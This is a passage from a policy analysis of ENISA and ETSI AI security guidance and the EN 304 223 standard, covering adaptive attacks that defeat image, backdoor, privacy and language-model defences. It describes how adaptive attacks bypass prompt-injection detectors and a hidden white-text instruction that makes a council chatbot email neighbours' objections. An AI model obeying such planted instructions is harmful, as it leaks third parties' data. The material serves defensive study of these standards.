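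By 2020, most researchers who proposed a defence knew that they should test it against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated all 13 of the recent defences they chose from leading conferences, although most of the original papers had included such tests. The attacks in those papers were often needlessly complicated or aimed at the wrong part of the defence, and simpler ones worked better. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that testers have to design an attack for each defence and can't rely on a standard collection of attacks instead.

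### How far ENISA and ETSI warned their readers

ETSI's Mitigation Strategy Report cites both of Carlini and Wagner's 2017 papers, one by Athalye and colleagues, and one by Tramèr and colleagues. Of these four, ENISA's bibliography lists only the two from 2017. ETSI opens its chapter on evasion by warning that most defences are "easily broken once the attacker can adapt to known mitigations". ENISA warns in its conclusion that adaptive attackers may bypass some controls. Readers who use the annexes to trace a threat to its controls, which is how the document works best, may never see that warning.

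The entries on particular defences also differ:

| Defence | ENISA | ETSI |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | May help; no warning | Less effective against adaptive attackers |
| Gradient masking | Little information may be enough for an attack; more queries may get around the control | Attackers can overcome it |
| Detectors | One example; no warning about adaptive attacks | Several examples, mostly with their inventors' good results |
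| Changing the inputs | Can make attacks harder; must not harm accuracy too much | Some methods effective; one attack survives image compression |

ETSI clearly did better on distillation and gradient masking, although "less effective" is a mild description of a defence that failed every time. It did worse on other entries, where it repeated favourable results that papers in its own bibliography had overturned:

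- ETSI reports that two ways of transforming images before classification are effective. They come from one of the defences that Athalye and colleagues reduced to 0%.
- ETSI recommends a detector that uses statistics from the network's layers. Carlini and Wagner had included its inventors' work among their ten methods.
- ETSI describes a statistical test that adds random noise to an input and watches how the scores change. Tramèr and colleagues had broken it as one of their 13.

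ENISA's advice to modify inputs has a similar problem. One of its sources proposes random resizing and padding, a defence whose accuracy Athalye and colleagues also reduced to 0%. Engineers choose defences from the individual entries, so such results need to appear there, not just in a general warning at the start of a chapter.

### The case for ENISA

ENISA said only that its controls could "raise the bar", and it called for benchmarks to compare them. It also recommended that companies regularly check for new attacks and defences. A team that followed this advice would soon have learned that distillation fails against attackers who know of it.

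This is a fair defence of the list as a whole, but a weaker one of the three examples. A reader warned that attackers may bypass some controls would still not know that attackers had already done so, or which controls were affected. A small company with money for two or three controls could have spent it on distillation.

Whether a weak defence makes attacks harder depends on how much effort it takes to get around, and how often attackers must repeat that effort. Getting around gradient masking takes skill the first time, but after somebody publishes the method or puts it into a program, the next attacker needs almost no effort. ETSI's argument that adaptive attacks are less likely because they take more effort is therefore weaker for a popular defence than for an obscure one.

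Some defences make repeated attempts expensive. Suppose a detector has an independent 90% chance of catching each attempt. Attackers who can retry freely have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts, since 0.9²² is about 0.1. If the service closes an account after each alarm, they need ten accounts on average, which may cost more than the attack is worth. The same detector is less effective in a car, because attackers can put stickers on road signs without an account.

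### Robust accuracy today

The benchmark that ENISA wanted already partly existed. In October 2020, Croce and colleagues launched RobustBench, a public ranking of image models by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that testers don't need to tune. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack and ran it on more than 50 published models. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had claimed, often by more than ten percentage points. ENISA's bibliography lists the AutoAttack paper, but no threat or control in the annexes refers to it.

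The most widely used test uses small colour photographs in ten classes and lets the attacker change each pixel by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, the same 0.03 as in the linear example. Under AutoAttack, the PGD-trained model's accuracy was 44%, down from the 47% reported in 2018. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024) reached 74% with a much larger model and large amounts of artificially generated training data. That model classified about 94% of unaltered photographs correctly, while ordinary models get nearly all of them right.

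This substantial gain came from improving adversarial training, not from hiding gradients. But an attacker can still make the model misclassify about a quarter of the photographs with changes that are hard to see. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that more data and computing would raise robust accuracy to about 90% at most. They found that people would also level off near 90%, because some of the altered photographs no longer clearly match their labels.

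These results are for tiny images. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, the best models on RobustBench scored around 60% in 2024, with permitted changes half as large. RobustBench also excludes most defences that use randomness or have no useful gradients, because a fixed set of attacks can make them look much more robust than they are. A company with such a defence still needs to test it with an attack designed for it, as Tramèr and colleagues argued.

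### Backdoors and privacy

Researchers have tested fewer of the defences against other attacks this way, but the results are similar. Spectral signatures and activation clustering, two of ETSI's methods for finding poisoned images, assume that poisoned and clean images look different inside the network. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi and colleagues (2023) designed poisoned data that make this difference much smaller. They also added some images that contain the trigger but have the correct label, so the network does not rely on the trigger alone. The backdoor still worked, and methods that depend on the difference largely missed it.

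In the surveillance camera example, this attacker would add photographs of people in the patterned T-shirt labelled both "policeman" and "civilian". The method can still catch a careless attacker, but if it finds nothing, that does not prove the data are clean.

Some defences against membership inference have failed in much the same way as gradient masking. MemGuard, which ETSI lists, disguises only the model's confidence scores. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo et al., 2021) described an attack that ignores those scores. It alters a record slightly and checks whether the model's answer changes, since answers tend to be more stable for records the model was trained on. The attack defeated MemGuard and similar defences. Differential privacy held up because it limits what an outsider can learn from the model by any method. Strong regularisation, which discourages a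 model from memorising individual records, also reduced the leak. Both defences can make the model less accurate.

### The same test on language models

Newer defences for language models have followed the same pattern as image defences, though neither ENISA's 2021 list nor ETSI's report was written for chatbots. Some aim to stop prompt injection and others jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. Developers often test these defences on a fixed list of known attacks.

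Zhan and colleagues tested eight defences in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) and bypassed all of them, with success rates above 50%. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences, most of which had originally been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. They used automated searches that learned from each failed attempt, and also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

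The 12 defences included special instructions in the prompt, additional training, and separate detectors that screen incoming text. Three of the four detectors let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. Carlini and Wagner had found much the same weaknesses in image detectors eight years earlier. *The Attacker Moves Second* had four authors who had already worked on attacks against image defences or closely related problems.

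Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that several defences that worked against fixed attacks did much worse against attacks adapted to them. Training Gemini on such attacks made it more resistant but not immune.

The best evidence that detectors can make attacks harder comes from Anthropic. In February 2025 the company invited the public to get past classifiers that screened both the questions to its Claude model and the answers. About 340 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and four of them got through all eight levels. Getting past the classifiers was possible, but it took far more work than copying a prompt from a website. Unlike the maker of a road-sign classifier, Anthropic can also see repeated attempts and close accounts.

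### Which controls should stay on the lists

The evidence supports using three defences, provided that companies state their limits. Adversarial training is the only broad defence against evasion that has repeatedly preserved a useful share of a model's accuracy under adaptive attack. Randomised smoothing, which ETSI describes, has a proof of robustness, but only for changes to the image within a small radius. Differential privacy provably protects individuals' records if *ε* is small enough. A company that adopts one of these defences should record the *ε* or radius where one applies, the accuracy lost, and the attacks it tried.

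The evidence partly supports using detectors, changing the inputs, making outputs less informative and searching the training data for backdoors. These defences can stop known or careless attacks and slow down others. They are most useful when an alarm has consequences, such as a blocked account or a human check, but companies should not treat them as proof that a model is robust. Ordinary access control, by contrast, keeps the attacker away from the data or the model and does not depend on the model detecting an attack.

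Defensive distillation and gradient masking should have been dropped from lists of defences against evasion before ENISA published its own list. The detector by Metzen and colleagues should not have been the only example of a detection tool, at least not without a note that Carlini and Wagner had defeated it.

ENISA could have prevented most of this by adding a column to its annex for the strongest published attack on each technique and that attack's result. For defensive distillation, the column would have listed a 2017 attack with a 100% success rate.

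## What does the European baseline standard require, and how is compliance checked?

EN 304 223, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), sets requirements that a company can fail to meet, whereas ENISA's lists and ETSI's reports on attacks and defences only give advice. The 16-page standard covers all kinds of AI systems, including generative AI, except those that academics build only for research and never deploy. It specifies a lot of security work but hardly addresses how well a model must resist attack.

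### From a British code to a European standard

The standard's text started in the UK. In 2023, Britain's NCSC and the American cybersecurity agency CISA led work on international guidelines for the secure design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance of AI systems. The British government then drafted a voluntary code of practice, consulted on it in 2024 and published it in January 2025. Hundreds of organisations and government departments from more than 20 countries commented on the two documents, according to ETSI's *A world first* (2026).

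The government also commissioned a guide to the code from Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the IT company Kainos. Sotiropoulos explained in *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* that the code would become the basis of a global standard at ETSI. ETSI published that standard, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and its own implementation guide, TR 104 128, *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), in May. The ETSI guide opens with almost the same sentence as the British one and often refers readers to British authorities. For a fraud detection system, for example, it recommends consulting the rules of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, so a bank in Frankfurt has to find the German and EU equivalents itself.

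National standards bodies examined and voted on the draft European Standard between 8 September and 8 December 2025, and ETSI adopted it the day voting closed. The national bodies had until 31 March 2026 to announce it and until 30 September to endorse it.

The European Standard kept the wording of the specification's provisions. The main change concerns 21 outside documents, including a quick guide from Google, a framework from Cisco and a beta version of an OpenAI policy. ETSI had listed them as necessary for applying the specification, but made them optional reading in the European Standard. This is an improvement, since hardly any company could have shown that it followed all 21, and several are the policies of firms that sell AI. The European Standard also refers to a new document, TS 104 216, on how to assess conformance.

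Several small errors remained in the standard after the national enquiry. One provision refers to clause 5.2.3 for details on securing data, but that clause is about suppliers. Another refers to clause 5.2.2 for provisions on open source, but that clause contains none. One definition still mentions "the voluntary Code", meaning the British code.

### Phases, roles and verbs

The standard has 13 principles, grouped into five phases of a system's life. Each principle contains two to nine numbered provisions. There are 72 provisions in all, which ETSI (2025) called "trackable principles" when it launched the specification. In an ETSI standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. ETSI allows the word "must" only in quotations.

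| Phase | Principles | Provisions with "shall" | Provisions with only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Raise awareness; design for security; manage risks; enable human responsibility | 18 | 8 |
| Development | Protect assets; secure the infrastructure; secure the supply chain; keep documentation; test | 22 | 9 |
| Deployment | Communicate with users and others affected | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | Provide updates; monitor behaviour | 3 | 5 |
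| End of life | Dispose of data and models properly | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 49 | 23 |

Four of the 49 provisions in the "shall" column also include a "should". For example, a company must investigate any outside provider it works with, but ensuring that the provider follows the standard is only a recommendation. A company that claims to conform must meet every requirement that applies to it, but it can set aside a recommendation that is not appropriate, for instance because of the type of model.

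Testing and monitoring are how a company would find out whether its defences work, but seven of the ten provisions on them are only recommendations, compared with 16 of the other 62.

ETSI assigns the work to five groups:

- Developers create or adapt a model or system.
- System Operators deploy it or maintain it.
- Data Custodians control who may use the data and keep the data intact.
- End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system.
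- Affected Entities are people and technologies that the system may affect even if they never use it.

One organisation can have several of these roles. The definition of Affected Entities contains another mistake, because it describes them as "not directly affected" by AI systems or their decisions. Taken literally, that excludes a customer whose payment a model blocks.

### The provisions that deal with attacks

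Provision 5.1.2-2, the broadest, requires Developers and System Operators to ensure that AI systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, and counts data poisoning as one type, so the provision covers both evasion and poisoning. The provision does not specify any defences, but in the guide ETSI suggests that companies write down each control they choose and link it to a test of whether it works. For possible controls, the guide refers them to the AI Exchange, an online catalogue from the non-profit OWASP. The standard does not reference ETSI's own Mitigation Strategy Report, though the guide recommends it for training developers.

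Under 5.1.3-1, Developers and System Operators must analyse threats and manage the risks. The analysis should cover attacks such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. These examples omit evasion, but the guide adds it for fraud detection, along with model extraction and tampering. Companies must also repeat the analysis whenever they add or change a setting. For example, if a bank speeds up its system by no longer checking transfers below €50, a thief can move €1,000 unchecked in 21 transfers. Repeating the analysis should reveal this risk.

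Provision 5.2.1-4.1 requires companies to check and clean data and inputs, and to do so again when they revise a model in response to feedback or continuous learning. It does not name a method for checking or cleaning.

Provision 5.2.2-2 applies to Developers who offer outsiders an API, which lets other programs query the model. They must apply controls that mitigate attacks through the API, such as a limit on the rate of queries. How much protection this gives depends on the limit. Copying the linear image classifier from the earlier example takes about 10,000 queries. An attacker could do this in less than three hours at 60 queries a minute. At 100 a day, it would take 100 days, or ten days with ten accounts. An attacker could copy a linear fraud model with 50 inputs in just 51 queries if it returns exact scores, so even 60 a minute is far too many. The standard doesn't specify a limit,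 and the guide's example for a language model provider recommends "X requests per minute per user" without giving a value for X.

Principle 8, which covers records, requires developers who supply parts of a model to others to publish cryptographic hashes, the same kind of fingerprints that ETSI recommended for training data. In its example for openly available models, ETSI suggests publishing the hashes in several places. This makes sense because an attacker who can replace a model file on a website can probably also replace a hash beside it. A matching hash does not rule out a backdoor that the developer built in.

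Developers must also document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how they used it. The record should include at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection. If somebody reports that an attacker altered a web page for two days in March, a developer can then check whether its dataset includes the altered version. ETSI notes that developers will probably discover poisoned data after training, "if at all".

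Under 5.2.5, every model and system that Developers release must be tested as part of a security assessment, and System Operators must test before deployment. The standard only recommends the measures that would make these tests more convincing. Companies should use independent testers with relevant skills, and Developers should share their findings with System Operators. Developers should also check whether outsiders could use the model's outputs to reconstruct the model or its training data. For fraud detection, the guide suggests replacing exact results with broad risk levels, though this may achieve little on its own, as the linear example showed.

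The monitoring requirements in 5.4.2 have a similar gap. System Operators must log what the system and its users do, but the standard only recommends analysing the logs for anomalies or signs of poisoning, so an operator could meet the requirement without ever reading them.

### A bank that fine-tunes an open model

Suppose a bank downloads an open model, fine-tunes it (trains it further) on its own payment records, and uses it to flag suspicious transfers. The guide works through a similar case, in which a software company adapts an open model and hosts it for customers.

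The bank is a Developer because it adapts the model, a System Operator because it deploys it, and a Data Custodian because it controls the payment records. Its fraud analysts are End-users. The customers whose transfers the model checks are presumably Affected Entities, whatever the definition says. These are the main requirements:

| Role in the bank | Duty | Provisions | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
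| Developer (data science team) | Assess the open model and evaluate it again before use | 5.1.2-4, 5.2.3-3 | Source, version and hash; scan of the file for malicious code; evaluation results |
| Developer | Keep an audit trail of models and datasets | 5.1.2-3 | History of every version |
| Developer | Document any public training data | 5.2.4-2 | Where the data came from, and how the bank obtained and used it |
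| Developer | Test the model before release | 5.2.5-1 | Report on evasion and other attacks |
| Developer and System Operator | Analyse threats, and repeat after each change of settings | 5.1.3-1, 5.1.3-1.1 | Dated threat models |
| System Operator (fraud department) | Apply controls to the risks found | 5.1.3-1.3 | Risk register with costs and reasons |
| System Operator | Test the system before deployment | 5.2.5-2 | Test results |
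| System Operator | Plan for recovery from attacks on the AI | 5.2.1-3 | Recovery plan; backups of a clean model and dataset |
| System Operator | Log system and user actions | 5.4.2-1 | The logs |
| System Operator | Tell analysts about limitations and unresolved threats | 5.3.1-2.1, 5.1.3-2 | User manual; dated warnings |
| Data Custodian (data office) | Confirm that the system's use suits the sensitivity of the data | 5.1.2-5 | Signed approval |
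| All three roles above | Check and clean the data | 5.2.1-4.1 | List of rejected records, with reasons |
| End-user (fraud analysts) | Protect sensitive data | 5.2.1-4 | Record of who opened which files |

ETSI rarely specifies the evidence, so the last column lists both records named in the guide and records that the duties imply. Affected Entities have no duties, but the bank should help them during and after a security incident.

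The bank may not know what data the open model's makers used, but it can still conform. Under 5.2.3-2, a System Operator that chooses a poorly documented model must justify the choice in writing, assess the risks, apply controls and share the documentation with End-users. ETSI's guide gives the example of a company that picks an undocumented fraud-detection model because it raises the fewest false alarms. The company scans the file for hidden code, tests the model against adversarial inputs, tries it first on low-risk cases and hires former members of the team that built it to help with testing. These precautions are sensible but could still miss a backdoor.

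Some provisions achieve less when one organisation has several roles. The standard requires Developers to inform System Operators of threats they cannot resolve, and recommends that Developers share test results. In the guide's example, testers find that attacks get past the model more often when a payment goes to a shop the customer has used before. A separate operator could then add a second check on large payments to familiar shops. At the bank, which has both roles, the data science team may never pass the finding on unless somebody has that job, so an assessor should look for a dated message to the fraud department.

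The rule on APIs does not apply if the bank uses its model only in-house. Thieves can still query the model by making small transfers between their own accounts and noting which ones the bank blocks. The guide notes that rate limits can be useful for other interfaces, such as a website. The bank's threat analysis under 5.1.3-1 would have to cover these probing transfers, because no other provision mentions them.

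In the guide's example of monitoring, a 20% rise in fraud signals triggers an investigation. The team finds distorted entries in recent training data, returns to an earlier version of the model and adds stricter checks on new data. The same alarm would miss an evasion attack, which lowers the number of signals. If the model normally flags 1,000 transfers a day, the alarm goes off at 1,200. If thieves learn to disguise 100 of the transfers it would have flagged, the number falls to 900 and the alarm doesn't go off. To notice the attack, the bank has to count the frauds that customers report later and check how many the model missed.

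### No attack strength and no pass mark

None of the 72 provisions specifies how strong an attack a system must withstand or how often it must do so. Provision 5.1.2-2 is impossible to meet if read strictly, because attackers can still fool even the best image classifiers, and ETSI concedes in 5.1.3-4 that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" whatever controls a company applies. A loose reading of 5.1.2-2 allows almost anything, because a company can always point to some measure it took.

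Suppose that two banks each test their models on 1,000 known fraudulent transfers. One bank replays the transfers unchanged, and its model flags 950. The other hires testers who know how its model works and can alter the amount, timing and recipient of each transfer, and its model flags 600. Both banks meet 5.2.5-1, which requires only that they test their models as part of a security assessment. The first bank's higher count is not evidence of how well its model would detect thieves who adapt.

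Cost gives companies further discretion. Under 5.1.3-1.3, System Operators weigh several considerations when choosing controls, including "the cost of implementation in line with their corporate risk tolerance". ETSI doesn't explain whether a company may also use cost to limit what it does under 5.1.2-2, but an assessor would probably accept this, since every budget is limited.

A company's risk tolerance need not reflect harm to other people. For example, regular adversarial testing and retraining might cost a bank €300,000 a year and prevent €450,000 of fraud, of which the bank would have to refund €200,000 and its customers would lose €250,000. This would save €150,000 overall but leave the bank €100,000 worse off, so a bank that considered only its own finances could decline to do it and still conform to the standard. The problem is worse for a hospital, because a patient bears most of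 the harm from a wrong diagnosis.

There is still a good case for flexibility. A single pass mark could not cover a spam filter, an X-ray classifier and a fraud detector. Image research commonly allows an attacker to change each pixel by up to 8 brightness steps, a limit that has no meaning for a bank transfer. Companies would also tune their systems to any fixed test, and defences that did well against fixed attacks have repeatedly failed against adaptive ones.

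Specific requirements would also age badly. If ETSI had turned the examples in ENISA's 2021 list into requirements, companies might now have to use defensive distillation, which researchers defeated in 2017. The standard is also meant for small organisations as well as banks. The guide lets a small team keep its risk assessments on a wiki page instead of adopting a formal risk framework.

These are reasons for ETSI not to choose the number, but they don't explain why a company need not set and record its own. A provision could require each company to record what it assumes attackers know and can change, what share of attacks the system has to stop, and how the system performed. For example, the bank might let testers who know the model alter any detail of a transfer, as long as they still steal at least 80% of the original sum, and require the model to flag 70% of such attempts.

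The record should also include the number of attempts, because it affects how uncertain the result is. If the model flags 70% of randomly chosen attempts, the uncertainty is about 3 percentage points either way with 1,000 attempts and about 13 with 50. ETSI cites Polemi and Praça's 2023 framework under four principles, including the one on testing, but did not adopt its idea of a minimum level of performance agreed in advance.

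In one example, ETSI's guide gives a company 48 hours to repair critical weaknesses in ordinary software, 14 days for moderate ones and 30 days for minor ones. It also recommends a month's notice before a model update. These figures are only illustrations, but they give a company and its customers something specific to discuss. The guide contains no comparable figure for attacks on a model.

### Who checks, and against what?

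A company can assess itself and declare that it conforms to a standard, a customer can assess its supplier, or an independent body can inspect and certify the company. EN 304 223 does not require certification and relies partly on customers, who must investigate their providers. For a fraud detection system, ETSI suggests asking cloud and other service providers for evidence that they follow the specification. If a provider has none, a small organisation can read the provider's documentation and record its conclusions.

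Much of the standard is easy to check. For example, companies must publish a policy on how outsiders can report security weaknesses, and an assessor only has to look for it on the website. Processes take more work to check. To find out whether a bank repeats its threat analysis, an assessor could list every change to the model's settings over the past year and ask for the analysis that went with each. Provision 5.1.2-2 is the hardest to check, because an assessor cannot tell from documents alone whether a system withstands attacks.

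ETSI states that verifying conformity is outside the guide's scope, and that companies may meet the provisions in ways the guide doesn't describe. A bank may therefore conform without following the fraud examples, and copying them doesn't guarantee that it will. ETSI does expect the guide to help people write test plans. Its advice to link each control to a test is a good start, because an assessor can then ask to see the control, the test and the result.

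Testing a model's security involves generating attacks, deciding what counts as a success for the attacker and knowing when to stop testing. For the fraud detector, an attack might succeed if the altered transfer still steals money and the model does not flag it. ETSI covers this kind of testing in *Security Testing of AI* (TR 104 066, 2024), a 32-page Technical Report that grew out of work once numbered SAI 003. The report can help testers choose methods, but a company cannot fail an assessment for ignoring it. Another ETSI document, from February 2025, describes test types and quality criteria for machine-learning systems, according to a list by KIOS, a research centre at the University of Cyprus.

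The guide also recommends open-source tools that come with ready-made attacks, such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. These are useful for catching weak models with little effort. But Tramèr and colleagues found that testers have to design an attack for each defence, so passing a toolkit's attacks is not enough to show that a model is robust. The guide comes closer to this advice when it recommends that a fraud detection company's penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, include adversarial examples designed to get past its detection algorithms. The standard does not require such a test, but an assessor who wanted to know whether a system withstands attacks would have good reason to insist on one.

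TS 104 216 is meant to provide the missing method for checking compliance. In the European Standard, ETSI describes it as guidance on how to evaluate AI systems against the provisions. It was still in development in January 2026, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a notice from techUK, the British technology industry's trade association. ETSI therefore adopted the requirements before it had finished the method.

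The value of a certificate depends on how TS 104 216 treats 5.1.2-2. If an assessor only has to confirm that the bank has a threat model and a test report, both banks in the example above would pass, and a certificate would be little evidence of how well either model resists a determined thief. If the assessor has to judge whether the attacks in the report were strong enough, different assessors may reach different verdicts until someone defines "strong enough" for each kind of system.

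### Adoption in 2026

The Estonian edition of the ETSI standard has been valid since 31 December 2025, and Slovenia published its edition on 6 January 2026. National bodies have to endorse a European Standard, so these dates are not evidence that any company uses the standard.

The standard began as a British government code, and techUK reported that the government planned to update that code to match. The government also wants to promote the standard to industry. In May 2026, ETSI said it had mapped the requirements to American and Singaporean guidance, which should save work for companies that sell in several markets. ETSI expects the standard to lower compliance costs but offers no figures. It promotes the standard as support for the AI Act, although meeting the standard creates no presumption of conformity with the Act.

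There is no evidence that any company or product has been certified against EN 304 223. ETSI's May 2026 article names none. An online shop that offers the Slovenian edition of the standard displays links to well-known certification bodies under the words "Get Certified", but these are sponsored listings and do not show that any of those bodies assesses companies against the standard.

Contracts may matter more than certificates. The AI Standards Hub, a British initiative that helps organisations use AI standards, expects companies to refer to EN 304 223 when buying AI systems and to use it as a source of evidence in audits. A bank, for example, could make the standard's requirements binding on a supplier by writing them into the contract. The bank itself would have to specify how strong the test attacks should be and what result counts as a pass.

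## Do these documents cover language models and agents?

A language model generates text piece by piece, and an agent uses a language model to take actions such as opening files or sending emails. EN 304 223 covers both, but mostly in general terms. The German and French cybersecurity agencies give more specific advice.

### GPT-3 as a classifier

ENISA's 2021 taxonomy lists GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as a supervised classification algorithm, like a program that tells cats from dogs. This is defensible in a narrow sense, because GPT-3 chooses each piece of text from about 50,000 options, and in training the right answer is whichever piece came next. But ENISA treats text only as data to process. It defines text as "a succession of characters", such as a tweet, and does not consider that a model might follow instructions in it.

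The label does little harm, because ENISA applies its controls to all algorithms. ENISA's description of evasion matters more. It says the attacker looks for small perturbations of the input that greatly change the output, which fits a sticker on a road sign but not a paragraph of hidden instructions. ENISA could hardly have foreseen prompt injection, which got its name in September 2022, nine months after the report came out.

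### Why prompt injection is different

In its guide to the baseline requirements, ETSI gives the example of a local council whose chatbot advises on and handles planning applications. Someone applying to build a garage could upload a description with an instruction hidden in white text on the white page, for the chatbot to mark the application as complete and email the applicant all the neighbours' objections.

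The attack works because the model receives instructions and data as a single sequence of text, which here contains the council's standing instructions, a planning officer's request and the applicant's document. Databases once had a similar problem, when attackers typed commands into web forms. Programmers solved it by sending the command and the visitor's entry to the database separately, so that the database never runs the entry as a command. A language model has no such separation. *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, from the security consultancy NCC Group, describes an instruction to a language model as "much more a suggestion".

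The attacker also doesn't need to keep the change small. Researchers who study evasion usually test whether a model's answer stays the same when the input changes slightly, which is the wrong test for documents. If the applicant changes a 2-metre wall to a 12-metre wall, the document differs by only one character, but the assistant's summary should change. A whole page of hidden instructions is a large change, but it should not make the assistant send any emails.

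A better requirement would concern the system's actions. If *u* is the officer's request, *d* is the document and *P*(*u*) is the set of actions that the request justifies, then the system should satisfy

actions(*u*, *d*) ⊆ *P*(*u*) for every document *d*

For the request "check whether this application is complete", the allowed actions *P*(*u*) might include reading the application and writing a note to the officer, but not sending email. Ordinary software outside the model can enforce this limit by refusing any other action, but it cannot guarantee that the note is correct. The hidden text may still cause the model to write "complete" when the site plan is missing.

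Finally, the harm depends on what the system has permission to do. Suppose 50 applicants try the attack and it works 2% of the time, so one succeeds on average. If the assistant can open only the application it is working on, the successful applicant gets perhaps five letters. If it can search an archive of 40,000 letters, the applicant may get all of them, even though the model is no easier to fool. None of the 11 controls that ENISA lists against evasion limits what a system may do after the model has been fooled.

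### ETSI's reports catch up

ETSI's revised Problem Statement (2025) does not name language models or prompt injection, although ChatGPT had been public for more than two years by then. The chatbots it describes date from 2016 and 2017, and its examples of evasion are still a few altered pixels and a traffic sign.

The definition is wide enough to include prompt injection. ETSI writes that changes to the input "can be very small", which does not exclude larger changes. It adds that the attacker need not break into the system, which "simply behaves as it should". This is a good description of an assistant following an instruction it found in a document. But readers who had never heard of prompt injection would not learn about it from ETSI's report.

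A year later, ETSI's *Understanding and Preventing Harm from Generative AI* (2026) described prompt injection properly. It distinguishes direct injection, where the user types the malicious text, from indirect injection. It counts jailbreaking and attempts to make a model reveal its hidden instructions as direct attacks. It explains that the risk grows considerably once an assistant can read emails, personal documents and an organisation's files. Possible results include stolen data, phishing and the execution of an attacker's code.

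ETSI describes indirect prompt injection in much more detail than it explains how to defend against it. It lists four measures in one sentence: good data hygiene, evaluation before deployment, user training and technical guardrails. It does not explain how to apply them, and the list omits limiting the assistant's permissions. User training will not help much against white text, which users cannot see. By comparison, the report has eight strategies against misinformation and about six pages on laws, including those of Australia and Utah.

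One of the eight strategies could make prompt injection easier. ETSI recommends that a model retrieve information from trusted databases before it answers, to reduce fabricated answers. But if the council's assistant retrieves earlier planning files, an applicant could have hidden an instruction in any of them. A database of official regulations is much safer than an archive of documents from the public, even if the council owns both.

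Most of the report is about people who use AI to harm others, through deepfakes, spam or malicious code. ETSI introduces the harms in the report by saying that people could cause all of them without generative AI, only more slowly and on a smaller scale. This is true of spam but not of prompt injection, which requires a language model to attack.

The report also describes an unusual form of data poisoning, in which some artists subtly alter the images they post online so that a company gets a worse model if it copies the images without permission and trains on them. ETSI's first suggestion is that companies use only data they own or have permission to use.

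### What EN 304 223 requires

The introduction to the standard names indirect prompt injection, but none of the 72 provisions mentions it. Nor does any provision mention agents. Several would still help the council, as long as somebody there already knows about the attack:

| Provision | Force | How it helps | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-6: give the system only the permissions it needs on other systems | Requirement | An assistant that only checks applications cannot send email | An assistant that needs email can still misuse it |
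| 5.1.3-1.2: manage the risks of superfluous functions | Requirement | If the assistant needs only text, switching off image input stops instructions hidden in pictures | Functions that the council needs |
| 5.1.2-2: withstand adversarial attacks | Requirement | The definition of an adversarial attack is wide enough to include prompt injection | How strong an attack, and how often |
| 5.2.1-4.1: check and clean data and inputs | Requirement | A check could find white text | It applies "when designing the model" and at revisions, not clearly to each upload |
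| 5.4.2-1: log system and user actions | Requirement | The council can trace what the assistant did before it sent an email | Analysing the logs is only a recommendation |
| 5.1.4-1: make human oversight possible | Recommendation | An officer can approve emails before they go out | The council may decide that oversight is not appropriate |
| 5.2.5-4.1: check that outputs do not give users unintended influence | Recommendation | Testers may find that users can take control of the assistant | Outsiders whose documents the assistant reads |

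The rule on permissions, 5.1.2-6, is the most valuable because it limits the damage even when the model follows an attacker's instructions. Its weakness is that ETSI ties permissions to what the system needs for its function. The council's assistant would need permission to read applications, look up old cases and email applicants, so the standard would allow all three, even though together they are all an attacker needs.

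NCC Group suggests a stricter approach, in which the functions available to a model depend on the data it reads. The assistant could send email while working from the council's own templates, but would lose that permission as soon as it opened an applicant's document. It could still draft a reply for an officer to send. This would stop the attack on the neighbours' letters without banning email altogether. EN 304 223 permits this design but does not require or recommend it.

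The provisions on prompts do not help much against malicious instructions in uploaded documents. Under 5.2.4-3, Developers should log changes to system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives its model. The log can expose an employee who tampers with those instructions, but it will not record an instruction in an uploaded document, because that leaves the system prompt unchanged.

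ETSI's guide is not binding, but it is more explicit than the standard about language models and agents. It lists prompt injection among the common threats, along with "excessive agency", which means that a system can act beyond its intended scope. It also defines agentic systems, and three of its four groups of scenarios involve language models.

### Is general wording enough?

ETSI presents EN 304 223 as suitable for agents. For its October security conference, ETSI (2026) scheduled a talk by its committee chair, Scott Cadzow, titled "EN 304 223 — setting the baseline for addressing agentic AI". In the slides for his 2025 workshop, Cadzow argued that "nothing is really new in AI" and that established principles still apply, including least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the access it needs.

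Much of this is true. The most reliable way to protect the neighbours' letters is to keep the assistant out of the archive, and a security engineer would have said the same about a human temp 30 years ago. General wording also stays useful for longer, because a provision that covered only white text in documents would miss instructions hidden in a sound recording.

In practice, though, a council that analyses its threats under 5.1.3-1 will probably start with the attacks the provision names, which are data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. It could work through all three, find that its supplier trained the model and that the training data contain nothing about its residents, and conclude that the risk is low. An assessor would struggle to show that the council had broken a rule.

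ETSI could fix much of this by adding indirect prompt injection to the examples in 5.1.3-1 and extending the duty in 5.2.1-4.1 to check inputs so that it also applies while the system is in use. Neither of these small changes would tie the standard to a particular defence.

### What the German and French agencies added

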